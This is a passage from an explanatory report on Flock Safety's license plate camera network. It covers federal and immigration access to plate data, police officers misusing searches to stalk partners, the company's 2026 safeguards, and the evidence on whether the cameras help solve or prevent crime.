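Langley released his first statement on June 19, 2025, in the middle of the CBP pilot. He rejected the idea of a federal "back door" and wrote that working with federal agencies was "not Flock's decision." Yet Flock itself had agreed to the pilot. Giannoulias's office said that Flock's leadership had been unaware of it, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*. If so, the statement was a mistake and not a lie, but a small-town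 police chief could hardly have known more about federal access than Flock's own leaders did.

Federal agencies also had access outside the pilots. Adams looked at the lists of sharing partners that 14 Illinois departments publish and found 551 agencies from outside the state on them, including the US Postal Inspection Service and an Air Force base.

Flock's competitors have had similar trouble. Within weeks, Giannoulias found that police in Forest Park, Illinois, had shared plate data with CBP through a Motorola Solutions system, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

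### California's sharing disputes

California's law is simpler to apply than Illinois's because it bars police from sharing plate reader data with any agency outside the state, whatever the purpose. California police shared it anyway, and 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate 'Immigration Protest' With AI-Camera System* reported that agencies elsewhere had used the data in searches for ICE.

In a February 2026 email to California police, Flock Safety (2026) acknowledged past out-of-state sharing and said stronger safeguards would have helped its customers comply. It said it had turned off the national lookup for every California agency in March 2025, then in June blocked new sharing with agencies outside the state and, with customers' consent, ended existing sharing. It also said it began blocking searches in July if their stated reasons mentioned immigration or reproductive health care,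 and that since December it has required officers to choose an offense type from a list.

Palo Alto police received that email on February 3, the day after neighboring Mountain View shut down all 30 of its cameras. Mountain View police had discovered that a nationwide setting had let federal agencies, including the ATF and the Air Force, search the city's license plate reads. A statewide lookup had also been on for 29 of the cameras since their installation. More than 250 California agencies had used it to run about 600,000 searches that the city had not authorized.

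Berkeley's civilian oversight body, the Police Accountability Board, wrote in *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) that Flock had silently turned on both settings. The board said the breach lasted more than a year because nobody was reviewing the access logs. Mountain View's police chief wrote that he no longer had confidence in the company.

In July 2025, Berkeley police found that other agencies had searched the city's data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP" through the statewide lookup, which state law allows. A ban on sharing data outside California does little to stop an officer in the state from running a search on a federal agent's behalf.

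In October 2025, California's attorney general sued El Cajon, a city near San Diego, accusing it of systematically and illegally sharing Flock data with federal agencies. The Berkeley board's March 2026 letter listed the case but did not mention a ruling. In November 2025, Oakland faced a lawsuit alleging that outside agencies had made millions of unauthorized searches of its Flock system. Its city council later approved a Flock contract 7–1, after significant amendments.

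### Whether customers control their data

Flock's usual response to critics is that its customers own their data and choose whom to share it with. This defense is stronger than critics usually allow. Under the company's rules, Texas police could search Danville's cameras only if both sides had opted in, and police officers, not Flock employees, ran the searches for ICE. The public knows about those searches because Flock keeps a permanent log and gives a copy to every agency involved, although most places don't legally require it to do either. The El Cajon lawsuit is also consistent with Flock's argument, because the attorney general sued the city and not Flock. A customer that controls its data may therefore also have to answer for sharing it illegally.

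The reply does not hold for Mountain View if Flock turned on the settings there without telling the police, or for the department that did not know CBP could search its cameras. A police department cannot control sharing it does not know about, even if it owns all the license plate records.

Flock's contracts also allowed it to share data more widely than its public statements implied. The ACLU (2025) reported that the default agreement with police departments let Flock share data with federal and local agencies for "investigative purposes," even if a department had restricted the data to its own officers.

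The contract proposed to Berkeley in March 2026 confirmed that the city owned its data. But it let Flock make any upgrades it thought necessary without the city's consent, and the oversight board blamed this clause for the unannounced changes in Mountain View. The contract also capped Flock's liability at a year's fees, roughly $65,000 to $80,000 per program, which gives the company only a weak incentive to get the settings right. Flock has since revised its terms. Haley (2026), the company's chief legal officer, wrote in August that the new terms leave sensitive decisions about sharing entirely to customers.

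Until that month, even a city that understood its settings could generally control only who searched its cameras, not why. Flock then introduced offense filtering, which lets a city allow a neighboring department to search for stolen cars, missing people or violent criminals but block searches for immigration enforcement. Danville needed this control in 2024. The customer, usually a police department, still chooses the settings, and the drivers whose movements are recorded have none of their own.

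### Federal access in late 2026

A Flock spokesperson told The Atlantic in November 2026 that Flock is the only major plate reader company without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, the parent department of ICE and CBP (Wilkins, 2026, *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*).

ICE can still ask local police to search Flock data on its behalf. *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that ICE has cooperative agreements with state and local law enforcement in more than 2,300 jurisdictions. Under one program, known as 287(g), ICE delegates immigration enforcement to local officers. Those officers presumably log in as local police, so Flock's restrictions on federal users would not affect them. 404 Media found that ICE had obtained Flock data through Florida's wildlife officers, who normally deal with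 endangered species and boating.

Flock's filters depend on officers giving honest reasons for their searches. Chad Marlow, a policy counselor at the ACLU, told The Atlantic that officers had entered "investigation," "hehehe" and "LOL" as reasons. An officer who knows that the word "immigration" will block a search can type something else, and may simply choose a false offense from the new menus. The required case codes should make searches easier to check afterwards, but only if someone compares them with the case files.

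It is unclear whether immigration searches are still rising. Wilkins's headline says that ICE's use is "spiking," but the article mentions only thousands of lookups, with no figures for different periods. The Texas searches rose sharply in early 2025, but the count stops that May. More recent logs would be hard to compare with that count because, in some states, Flock now blocks the words that the Danville researchers looked for. If fewer entries mention immigration, police may be running fewer such searches or describing them differently.

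Hot lists give ICE another way to use the camera network. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass, 2026) reported that agencies across the country use a hot list that targets immigrants on ICE's behalf. A filter on search reasons would not stop alerts from such a list, because they do not begin with an officer's search.

ICE also has its own access to plate data through a mobile app that relies on commercial suppliers, including Motorola Solutions, according to Biometric Update. An agent who scans a plate can get the registered owner, associated addresses, linked people and patterns of repeated travel. The agent can also receive an alert when a camera in the national network detects a car on an ICE watch list. In November 2026, Immigration Analytics' *ICE License Plate Readers* (2026) relayed a report that ICE officers were scanning plates at random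 despite the department's privacy rules, while the agency moved to extend its contract for nationwide plate data. A city that drops Flock to keep its drivers' data from ICE therefore also needs to check who its next supplier sells to.

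## How officers misused searches, and what the safeguards catch

Some police officers have used Flock to follow wives, former girlfriends and other people they had no professional reason to look up. The most thorough count comes from The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), published August 2. It found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, and in 46 of the cases the officer used Flock. The Post's reporters read thousands of pages of court documents and internal police reports and interviewed seven alleged victims. Many of the cases had already been in the local news, and the Institute for Justice had compiled some of them.

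In 26 of the 50 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a partner, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. The true share may be higher, because in other cases the authorities did not say whom the officer was searching for.

A longer list, the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), had 279 incidents by early December. It includes camera errors and other brands of plate reader, so the total is not a count of officers who misused Flock. In one case, prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, obtained an indictment on 100 felony counts against an officer accused of searching more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. Police in San Jose, California, fired an officer accused of tracking a domestic violence victim for her abuser. An officer in Charlotte, North Carolina, allegedly looked up an undercover investigator's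 car because a drug suspect asked him to.

The list had just over 150 cases in late August, according to *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026). It probably grew so fast because more people were looking for cases. Many of the new entries followed an internal audit or a reporter's questions, and some of the searches were years old.

Flock's defenders say the cases are rare. The company told the Post that it has 140,000 active users, so the 46 known cases amount to about one user in 3,000. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock, called the problem "truly a nonissue" and compared the cases with the hundreds of thousands of police officers nationwide. That comparison should exclude officers without a Flock account. More importantly, nobody knows how many users have misused the system without getting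 caught.

Some departments that checked found several offenders at once. Albany, Georgia, fired five officers in July, and the institute lists seven sheriff's employees in Hall County, Georgia, who resigned or lost their jobs over Flock searches. These departments may be unusual, because an audit that finds nothing rarely makes the news. Even so, these cases make it unlikely that the Post had found nearly everyone.

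### 717 searches for one car

Christopher Goodson joined the police department in Haines City, Florida, in March 2022. According to an arrest affidavit that WSB-TV's *Affidavit* (2026) describes, he searched Flock for his estranged wife's vehicle 717 times between September 1, 2024, and June 30, 2026. He did it on and off duty, using his department-issued laptop and phone.

After a few early searches, he ran 86 in August 2025 and 280 in September, when he averaged more than nine a day. He ran 72 in October, 104 in November and 68 in December. Those five months account for 610 of the 717 searches, or 85%.

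The software required a reason for each search, and Goodson entered ordinary police reasons, including road rage, drug possession, theft, fleeing police and assault. Investigators found that his wife had never been part of a criminal investigation and that nobody had linked her car to a crime.

Flock's audit log held a record of all this for almost two years, but the department apparently learned of it from Goodson himself. On August 10, 2026, he told his supervisor that his wife had texted him that The Washington Post had contacted her about a story. He admitted to "several inquiries" and said he had wanted to know where his children were when they were with her. Police arrested him the next day on one count of official misconduct and one computer offense. The department put him on paid leave and said it would keep using Flock.

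### How cases come to light

Reporters exposed several other Florida cases by requesting audit logs and looking for plates that one officer had searched repeatedly. In Sarasota, a USA Today reporter noticed that an officer had searched for a single vehicle about 335 times, including 121 times in one day in June, according to *Sarasota Police Officer Arrested For Misuse of Controversial Surveillance System* (Southworth, 2026). The department learned of the searches from the reporter's email, then arrested and fired the officer. Journalists at TCPalm, a local news site, found a Pinellas County deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

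In September, Vero Beach police put an officer on leave after a news outlet asked about possible misuse. On December 2, *Vero Beach officer arrested, accused of misusing Flock camera system* (Sutton, 2026) reported the arrest of an officer who is probably the same man. Investigators say the arrested officer ran about 360 searches for plates connected to people in his personal life.

Victims have a harder time finding out. Marci Bakely of Jefferson, Georgia, told the Post that her ex-boyfriend, Michael Steffman, always seemed to know where she had been. Steffman was the police chief of nearby Braselton. Bakely put up cameras at home and asked mechanics three times to check her car for trackers. In July 2024, Steffman told her he had looked her up on Flock and promised never to do it again.

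Months later, Bakely entered her plate on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects audit logs released under public records laws. She found that Steffman had searched for her and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. A judge still refused Bakely a restraining order in August 2025 because she could not prove that the stalking was continuing. The department Steffman ran held the live log that might have proved it. State agents arrested him that November, and he died before trial.

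Colleagues sometimes notice misuse first but do not always report it. In Orange City, Florida, an officer saw a colleague with a picture of his ex-girlfriend's license plate on his screen and warned him that he could get in trouble, according to an affidavit quoted in 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*. The colleague said he would stop. An audit came only after complaints about his behavior, and it found about seven months of repeated searches for three vehicles, according to News 6's *Orange City officer accused of stalking woman using license plate readers* (2025).

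In Jerome County, Idaho, the lieutenant in charge of Flock noticed many unexplained searches marked "test," according to East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife's vehicle*. The sheriff had run them. He told the state attorney general that he had been checking the system's reliability, and the attorney general decided he could not prove a crime.

Departments also catch misuse in their own audits, and since April 2026 Flock has offered a tool to help them. The Savannah Police Department in Georgia fired six employees in August after the tool flagged their searches, according to *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026).

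In all of these cases, the audit log preserved evidence of the misuse, but for a long time nobody read it. Only 13 states require police to audit plate reader searches, according to New York University researchers cited by the Post.

### Why a reason field stops little

With a free-text field, software can check that an officer typed a reason for a search, but not whether the reason is true. In a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice obtained the reasons for 230,000 searches over two years. Nearly a third were "cj," "stolen" or "inv." One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

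In Joplin, Missouri, a local group opposed to Flock found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and that fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case. Most of the searches may have been proper, but an auditor has no way to tell, because an officer looking for his ex-wife can enter "drugs" as the reason, just as an officer looking for a drug dealer would.

A plausible false reason for a search is harder to catch than a silly one, as with Goodson's road rage and theft cases. An officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, labeled searches for his girlfriend as "welfare" checks, and according to an affidavit, he used Flock to see whether she had gone to an abortion clinic. He pleaded no contest to misusing the system and received six months in jail.

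The field still has some use once investigators suspect an officer. They can compare his stated reasons with the department's case files and use any false ones as evidence against him.

### What Flock changed in August

Eleven days after the Post published its investigation, Langley announced changes to the system. Several make optional safeguards mandatory for police customers by January 1, 2027.

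| Change | Required? | What it blocks | What it only records | What customers still control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day default retention | No | Searches of reads more than a week old | Nothing | The number of days |
| Audit Assistance | Yes | Nothing | Unusual searches, for an administrator to review | What to do about them |
| Proactive lockout | Yes | Further searches by a flagged user | The activity that set it off | When to restore access |
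| Case codes | Yes | Searches without a code, except in emergencies | The code or the emergency override | How closely to check the codes |
| Offense filtering | No | Outside searches for offenses a city excludes | The offense the officer chose | Which offenses to allow |

Offense filtering mainly concerns immigration and other searches by outside agencies. The other four changes bear directly on private misuse.

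### Seven days instead of 30

If a city's cameras make 10,000 reads a day, the city stores 300,000 reads at any time with a 30-day retention period and 70,000 with a seven-day period, a reduction of 77%. The percentage is the same for any steady rate of reads. A commuter whose plate is read 40 times a week would have 40 reads on file instead of about 170.

Flock says about 90% of searches cover only the previous week. If that is right, a city could delete records after seven days, removing more than three-quarters of them, and most police work would barely change. The other 10% of searches would lose only the results more than seven days old.

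Flock has described the 90% in two ways, however. Langley's post applies it to searches "without a full plate," while ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) quotes the company as saying "roughly 90 percent of all searches." An officer who has only a description is usually looking for a car that has just left a crime scene, while one with a full plate knows which car to follow and may want to see weeks of its movements. So if the figure covers only searches without a full plate, the shorter period could affect many more than a tenth of all searches.

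The searches that do need older reads may also be unusually important. Gioino reports that after a gunman killed two people at Brown University on December 13, 2025, Providence police searched Flock's 30 days of history and found that a suspect's car had passed their cameras 14 times since December 1. A seven-day limit would have erased the earliest of those reads, although the later ones might have been enough to identify the car.

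Flock's answer is Evidence Mode, which lets detectives preserve particular reads for an active investigation. It cannot recover deleted reads, so it helps only if the police know within a week which ones they need. The ACLU worries that Evidence Mode could preserve too much. It quotes Flock as saying that when a search is "tied to a case number, that data is preserved." If "that data" means every read a search returns, requiring a case number for every search could keep large amounts of data on innocent drivers well past the seven days. If detectives have to pick out individual reads, as Langley's post suggests, the risk is much smaller.

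The cut to seven days also changes only the default for new police customers. Existing customers keep their current retention period unless they choose to change it. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Gioino that the seven days were "just a recommendation." Contracts can differ from Flock's default. The Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general found an agreement that let Flock keep data for five years.

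Even so, EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) calls the new default the most consequential change. Flock has sometimes charged customers for longer retention, and EFF expects that some cities will not want to pay.

A shorter retention period limits what an officer can learn about someone's past. Most records of where a new boyfriend drove over the previous month, for example, would be gone. But it would have done little to stop Goodson when he was searching most often, because someone who checks a car nine times a day needs only the latest read.

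### Audit Assistance and lockouts

Audit Assistance, the tool Savannah used, looks for suspicious patterns in officers' searches and notifies an administrator. It can flag an officer who keeps searching for the same vehicle or searches while off duty, according to the Post. Techlicious (2026) adds the example of an officer who looks up one plate under several case numbers. More than a third of Flock's customers had turned the tool on by mid-August.

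The tool has caught people. Besides the Savannah firings, Flock credits it with the five in Albany, and the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, said it had exposed deputies there. But all three agencies chose to turn it on, and agencies that volunteer for an audit tool are probably more likely to act on what it finds. Making it mandatory will bring in departments that are less interested in using it.

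Sarasota police told Southworth that they had used Flock's Audit Assistance tool since its launch in April 2026, yet they learned about their officer from a reporter in August. If the day with 121 searches was in June 2026, as seems likely, the tool either failed to flag an extreme case or flagged it to someone who did not act. The public account does not show which happened, so it is unclear whether the software or the supervision needs fixing.

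The ACLU points out that no independent party has tested the tool. The arrests show that it finds some offenders, but nobody knows how many there are, so it could be catching 95% of them or 5%. A fair test would add known cases of misuse to real search logs, then measure how many the tool found and how many honest officers it flagged.

Alerts also work only if the person reading them is honest and attentive. Some misuse cases involve police chiefs. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, both the chief and the deputy chief resigned over allegations that they had used Flock to track the chief's ex-wife. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged a detective who had been investigating a fellow officer's misuse of Flock and had allegedly misused it himself. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice (2026), says the institute's Norfolk lawsuit shows that audits cannot work when too few people are doing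 them.

The lockout is stronger because it takes effect without a supervisor. When a user's activity meets Flock's criteria for abnormal behavior, the software suspends the account until an administrator reviews it. A lockout like this could have cut off Goodson in August 2025, before he ran most of his searches. It will be less effective against infrequent misuse, such as looking up an ex-wife once a month, because those searches will look much like a detective's on a slow case. A threshold low enough to catch them would also lock out working detectives.

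### Case codes

From January, officers must enter a case code from their department's records system, which should make casual misuse more difficult. They can no longer just type "inv", and an auditor who looks up a false code will find a real file that has nothing to do with the car.

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, had urged this change. He told the Post that case numbers would "make lying harder and detection easier" in a department managed well enough to care. Langley eventually agreed and told the BBC that the civil liberties groups were right. The ACLU then responded coldly to the requirement, saying officers had easily evaded earlier rules about giving reasons for searches.

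Southworth asked whether the software would check the codes against the department's records to confirm that the cases exist, but got no clear answer from the city or the police. Even that check would miss an officer who used the number of a real but unrelated case. Investigators in Sumter County, Florida, say a detective arrested in July did this to disguise searches for her husband's ex-wife. To catch such searches automatically, the software would also have to compare the plate with the contents of the case file.

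The requirement covers only police. Capelouto notes that businesses and homeowners' associations also have Flock cameras, often with less oversight. Their systems usually include far fewer cameras than the police network, but a neighbor or store manager with a grudge could also misuse them.

### Old log-ins and outside intruders

These rules help little if a department loses track of who has an account. MacMillan, Harwell and Schaffer (2026), in *Cops left the force. They kept tracking people*, found at least 11 cases in which officials discovered that unauthorized users had accessed Flock databases. One former investigator left a Georgia sheriff's office in 2021, kept his log-in and searched more than 60 times over the next five years. After a tip, police charged him with stalking his wife. The sheriff's office admitted that it had not regularly checked who had access.

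An officer in Akron, Ohio, could still run searches while on leave after a fatal shooting, and again while suspended. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's credentials to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times.

Flock now requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on the user's phone, which makes it harder to use a borrowed or stolen password. This requirement does not stop a former officer whose account is still open, because he still has his phone. Only the department can fix that, by closing accounts when people leave.

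The second proof of identity matters more against outsiders. In November 2025, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock for not requiring police customers to use it. They warned that a stolen police password could give a criminal or a foreign spy access to the movements of millions of drivers. The following month, 404 Media reported that security researchers had found live feeds from dozens of Flock's video cameras that anyone could watch online without a password. Flock said the cause was a limited configuration error, which it had fixed.

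Besides adding the new log-in rule, Flock hired the security firm Bishop Fox to review its products, Langley said in August. He said the company would publish a summary of the findings and repairs in September. Flock also set up a program for researchers to report flaws and get credit for finding them. These steps are standard for a company that holds sensitive data, and Flock took them nine years after its founding.

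### The product announced in December

Flock Safety's latest attempt to prevent misuse is a license plate reader (LPR) with stronger guardrails, which it calls "responsible LPR." The company promised it along with the December layoffs (DiRienzo, 2026, *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech*).

Flock promised stronger protection before the August requirements had taken full effect, when no one could yet see how well the mandatory tools worked. How much the product adds will depend on whether it reaches cameras already installed and whether police departments can turn the guardrails off. If it is an optional purchase, the departments with the weakest supervision may be the last to buy it.

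### Safeguards or warrants

EFF's main objection would stand even if every safeguard worked. It argues that a company should not decide how much privacy people have, because the company can later drop any rule it adopted voluntarily. In EFF's view, the audit tools address a danger that Flock created by recording all cars all the time. At a minimum, EFF wants police to get a warrant before searching stored plate reads for a particular vehicle.

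A warrant rule would stop officers from approving their own searches, as they did in the stalking cases. Goodson would have had to persuade a judge that his wife's car was evidence of a crime. The rule would not prevent every abuse, because officers can also misuse alerts. According to the Post, a Florida deputy put a young actress on a watch list in a competing system and nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her.

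Flock told the Post that it is not "capable or responsible for mandating a warrant." Langley argues more broadly that some misuse is inevitable in any police tool, and that the company should help departments catch it without making the tool useless. "I don't think that Flock created police abuse," he said in an interview that Southworth quotes. He has called the misuse a trade-off he can accept, given that Flock says it supports more than one million criminal investigations a year.

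Officers also misuse other police databases. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Rankin and Lauer that officers have long run "curiosity searches" in them, and the Sarasota officer allegedly misused the state's driver records as well as Flock. But driver records mostly show where someone lives, while Flock can show where she went that morning. That information is far more useful to a stalker, and the tracking is much harder for her to avoid.

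Police also worry about delay. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises agencies and technology vendors, told the Post that officers usually need plate information quickly. Waiting for a judge could slow the response to an active threat. An emergency exception would cover a kidnapping, but probably not a routine burglary in which the car is still nearby. If most searches involve plate reads from the past week, many may come early in an investigation, when a delay would do the most harm, though Flock's figure does not show how many could have waited a few hours.

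## What the cameras do for solving and preventing crime

The argument for accepting these risks is that the cameras help police deal with crime. That can mean helping to solve particular cases, raising the share of crimes police solve, or reducing crime.

A case file can show that cameras helped in one investigation. To show that cameras help police solve a larger share of crimes, researchers have to compare clearance rates with and without them. The clearance rate is the number of cases police close divided by the number of crimes reported. Police usually clear a case by arrest, but they can also clear one if the suspect has died, the victim will not cooperate or prosecutors decline to proceed. To show that cameras reduce crime, researchers have to compare the number of crimes with and without cameras and rule out other reasons for a change.

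### The Brown University case

After a gunman killed two students and wounded nine other people at Brown University in Rhode Island in December 2025, police had no name and no license plate. Then they received a tip through a Reddit post that "blew this case right open," the state's attorney general said in Ocean State Media's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting*.

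The witness had noticed a man in a campus bathroom hours before the shooting, dressed wrong for the weather. He had also seen someone who looked like the person police were seeking with a Nissan that had Florida plates, according to WBUR (2025). Police searched the reads from more than 70 Flock cameras around the city for a matching car and got its full plate number. They traced the plate to a rental company. They then obtained footage of the suspect and a rental agreement with his real name, Claudio Manuel Neves Valente, CBS News reported. Less than a week after the shooting, police found him dead in a storage unit in Salem, New Hampshire.

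The cameras made all 14 reads of the Nissan before the shooting, when nobody was looking for it. The case is therefore a strong argument for storing reads of every car, at least for a while.

But without the tip, police would have had no reason to pick out one gray Nissan among all the cars in Providence. The cameras may also have helped less late in the search. After leaving Rhode Island, Neves Valente covered the rental car's plate with one from Maine. Flock's spokesman told WHDH, a Boston television station, that the company's software takes account of switched plates. But according to WBUR, it was video footage that showed him near the home of Nuno Loureiro, an MIT professor who was also shot dead, and about an hour later at the storage facility.

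Police might have found the car without Flock by going through other cameras' footage or asking rental companies about gray Nissans, but that would probably have taken longer.

Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has compiled a database of many other cases like this, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. A count of arrests would miss one benefit of the cameras. In Forbes' *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City* (2024), the police chief of San Marino, a wealthy town near Los Angeles, said they also help his officers drop false leads.

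### Flock's claim to help solve one crime in 10

In early 2024, Flock announced that its technology was instrumental in solving 10% of reported crime in the United States. The claim came from a company white paper, *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?*, for which Flock surveyed its police customers from April to June 2023 about the number of crimes they had solved. Flock excluded minor offenses and discarded answers that did not meet its criteria, leaving 123 agencies. Forbes gives the sample as 246 customers, so Flock may have discarded half. The company then extrapolated to all its customers and estimated that police use Flock to solve more than 700,000 crimes a year.

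A case counted as "solved using Flock" if a police department credited Flock with helping, whether or not the case would have been solved without it.

In the white paper, one additional Flock camera per sworn officer was also correlated with a 9.1% higher clearance rate. A department with 100 officers would need 100 more cameras to test this. Lexington, Kentucky, had 100 cameras in total when Forbes wrote about it.

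Both of the paper's listed authors were Flock employees, according to IPVM. The paper also acknowledged help from two academics, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University and Richard Helfers of the University of Texas at Tyler. In 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*, Nhan later said he "would have done things much differently." He had found police departments' records too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis. According to 404 Media reporting quoted in Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock’s ALPRs Reduce Crime… So Long As Flock Controls*, he and Helfers had joined the study late, and Flock was recommending which departments they should approach for their next paper.

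Six criminal justice academics told Forbes they found the conclusions problematic. Jeffrey Fagan, a law professor at Columbia University, doubted the paper would survive peer review. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared surveying Flock's customers to predicting an election by asking only one's friends.

Flock now uses a different figure. Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) reports that its technology helped solve about 20% of the cases that police cleared in its customers' jurisdictions in 2025. Nearly 700 agencies answered the survey, but the 20% figure comes from 307 that estimated Flock's share of their solved cases. Flock weighted their estimates using FBI crime data, which keeps a small town's estimate from counting as much as a big city's but does not make either more accurate.

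The 10% and 20% figures are hard to reconcile. Flock estimates that its customers' jurisdictions have a little over 40% of the nation's crime. If those jurisdictions solve crimes at about the national rate, 20% of their solved cases would be about 8% of all solved cases nationwide. Most reported crimes go unsolved, as Flock points out, so the newer survey implies that Flock helped solve at most about 4% of reported crime. The surveys covered different offenses, which may explain some of the gap, but the 10% claim looks far too high even by Flock's later numbers.

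Flock's claim that it supported a million investigations in 2025 comes from the same survey. That total includes cases where Flock only provided a lead or helped a neighboring department. Flock describes the numbers as "directional estimates."

### Cases police would have solved anyway

Even a perfect count of cases that involved cameras would not show how many extra cases police solved because of them. Suppose two similar cities each have 1,000 car thefts a year, and only one installs cameras.

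| | Thefts cleared before | Thefts cleared after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with cameras | 80 | 100 | +20 |
| City without cameras | 80 | 95 | +15 |

Say detectives in the first city used the cameras in 40 of their 100 cleared cases. The police chief could truthfully report that cameras helped solve 40 car thefts. But the other city cleared 15 more thefts than before without cameras, perhaps because more owners had GPS trackers. The first city would probably have improved by about the same amount without them, so the cameras account for about five extra cases. Detectives used the cameras in the other 35 cases too, but would probably have solved them another way.

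The comparison works only if the two cities would have changed in the same way without the cameras. If the first city also hired more detectives, some of the five cases are due to them. If the second city's police asked the first to search its cameras, the cameras' real benefit is more than five cases. This does happen. More than three-quarters of the agencies in Flock's survey said they help neighboring departments at least monthly.

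A count also tends to leave out failures. Departments announce arrests that followed an alert, but seldom searches that led nowhere. A fair audit would compare all searches and alerts with their results. The Los Angeles inspector general's review of alerts came close, but it did not show how many of the recovered cars police would have found anyway. Search logs are harder to audit this way when officers link few searches to a criminal case, as in Joplin, Missouri.

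### Independent research on clearance rates

The most detailed independent study of whether fixed cameras help police solve cases is *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (2019). Christopher Koper and Cynthia Lum, criminologists at George Mason University, examined a network of nearly 100 readers in Charlotte, North Carolina. Police appeared to get better at solving car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras, but once the researchers accounted for differences between the cases, they could no longer distinguish the improvement from chance, according to Reason Foundation. The number of cameras in an area had almost no relationship to the number of cases solved there.

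A much larger 2026 study by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, compared 216 police agencies that had installed fixed cameras with agencies that had not. Vehicle theft clearances rose about 16% after the cameras went live. Mourtgos and Adams put the comparison group at about 1,800 agencies in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, while Reason Foundation gives 3,108.

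Police nationwide cleared 8.2% of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023, so a 16% improvement on that rate would raise it to about 9.5%, or 13 more cleared cases per 1,000 thefts. Clearances began rising in the last months before departments switched the cameras on. Mourtgos and Adams do not credit the cameras with the whole increase, explaining that departments often buy them as part of a wider push against car theft.

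They also found no detectable rise in the share of stolen cars that police recovered, although recovered cars turned up about six hours sooner. Yet 42% of the agencies that answered Flock's survey said Flock was involved in at least half of their recoveries. Both findings can be true if cameras are often the first to spot stolen cars that someone would soon have found abandoned on the street.

Atlanta, where Flock is based, has also seen little improvement in clearance rates. Police cleared 9.9% of vehicle thefts in 2021 and 10.2% in 2025, and the clearance rates for burglary and robbery barely changed, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026). The homicide clearance rate fell from 53.4% to 48%. Over roughly the same period, the number of cameras whose footage police could view directly grew from 3,300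 to more than 28,000.

Most of those cameras are probably not plate readers, since the program also includes doorbell and security cameras. There is no comparison city either. A wave of Kia thefts pushed the clearance rate for stolen vehicles down to 3.9% in 2024, and it might have fallen further without cameras. The Atlanta figures are better evidence against the larger claims for the technology. In February 2026, Langley wrote that an Atlanta detective had used Flock to solve 35 homicides in 2025. That may be true, but the city's homicide clearance rate that year was its lowest since at least 2021, according to FBI data. The police chief had put the rate at 77.55%, and the department did not explain the difference.

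### Whether the cameras reduce crime

Plate readers could reduce crime by helping police lock up people who would otherwise steal more cars, or by making thieves afraid of getting caught. Deterrence works only if potential thieves notice that the risk has gone up, according to *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*.

Flock's marketing has relied on simple before-and-after comparisons. It said its cameras cut crime in San Marino by 70%, citing a fall in residential burglaries from 32 in the first five months of 2020 to seven in the same months of 2021. Forbes checked a longer period and found 60 burglaries in 2019, the year before the cameras arrived, and 63 in 2023. In Dayton, Ohio, Flock advertised a 43% drop in a neighborhood's crime rate between 2018 and 2020, although its cameras only went up in March 2020. The company told Forbes that such case studies were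 meant to show how different communities use its technology.

Cities often buy cameras after a bad year for crime, and crime tends to return to more ordinary levels after such a year. Crime would then fall after the purchase even if the cameras had no effect.

Randomized trials avoid this problem because researchers choose by chance which places get the technology. The trials of plate readers are more than a decade old and tested readers on patrol cars, not networks of fixed cameras. Lum and her colleagues sent patrols with readers to places where car theft was common and found no detectable effect on theft. *Micro Places*, a summary from the research center CEBCP, rates the study as very rigorous, but Lum's team wanted longer tests in places with more crime.

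*Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012) found that patrols with license plate readers made more arrests and recovered more stolen cars, but thefts did not fall. A 2013 study by Koper and two colleagues compared patrols with readers to patrols that checked plates by hand. Drug crime fell in the weeks after the reader patrols but rose on the routes with manual checks. Car thefts fell only on the manual routes, according to Reason Foundation. Neither trial provides much evidence about a network that monitors the same roads all day and stores every read.

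Atlantic City, New Jersey, installed fixed readers on every road in and out of the city. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader*, found fewer shootings, vehicle thefts and property crimes afterwards, but no drop in violent crime overall. Police had launched another crime-fighting program the same month, and the researchers had no comparison city, so they could not tell which measure had worked.

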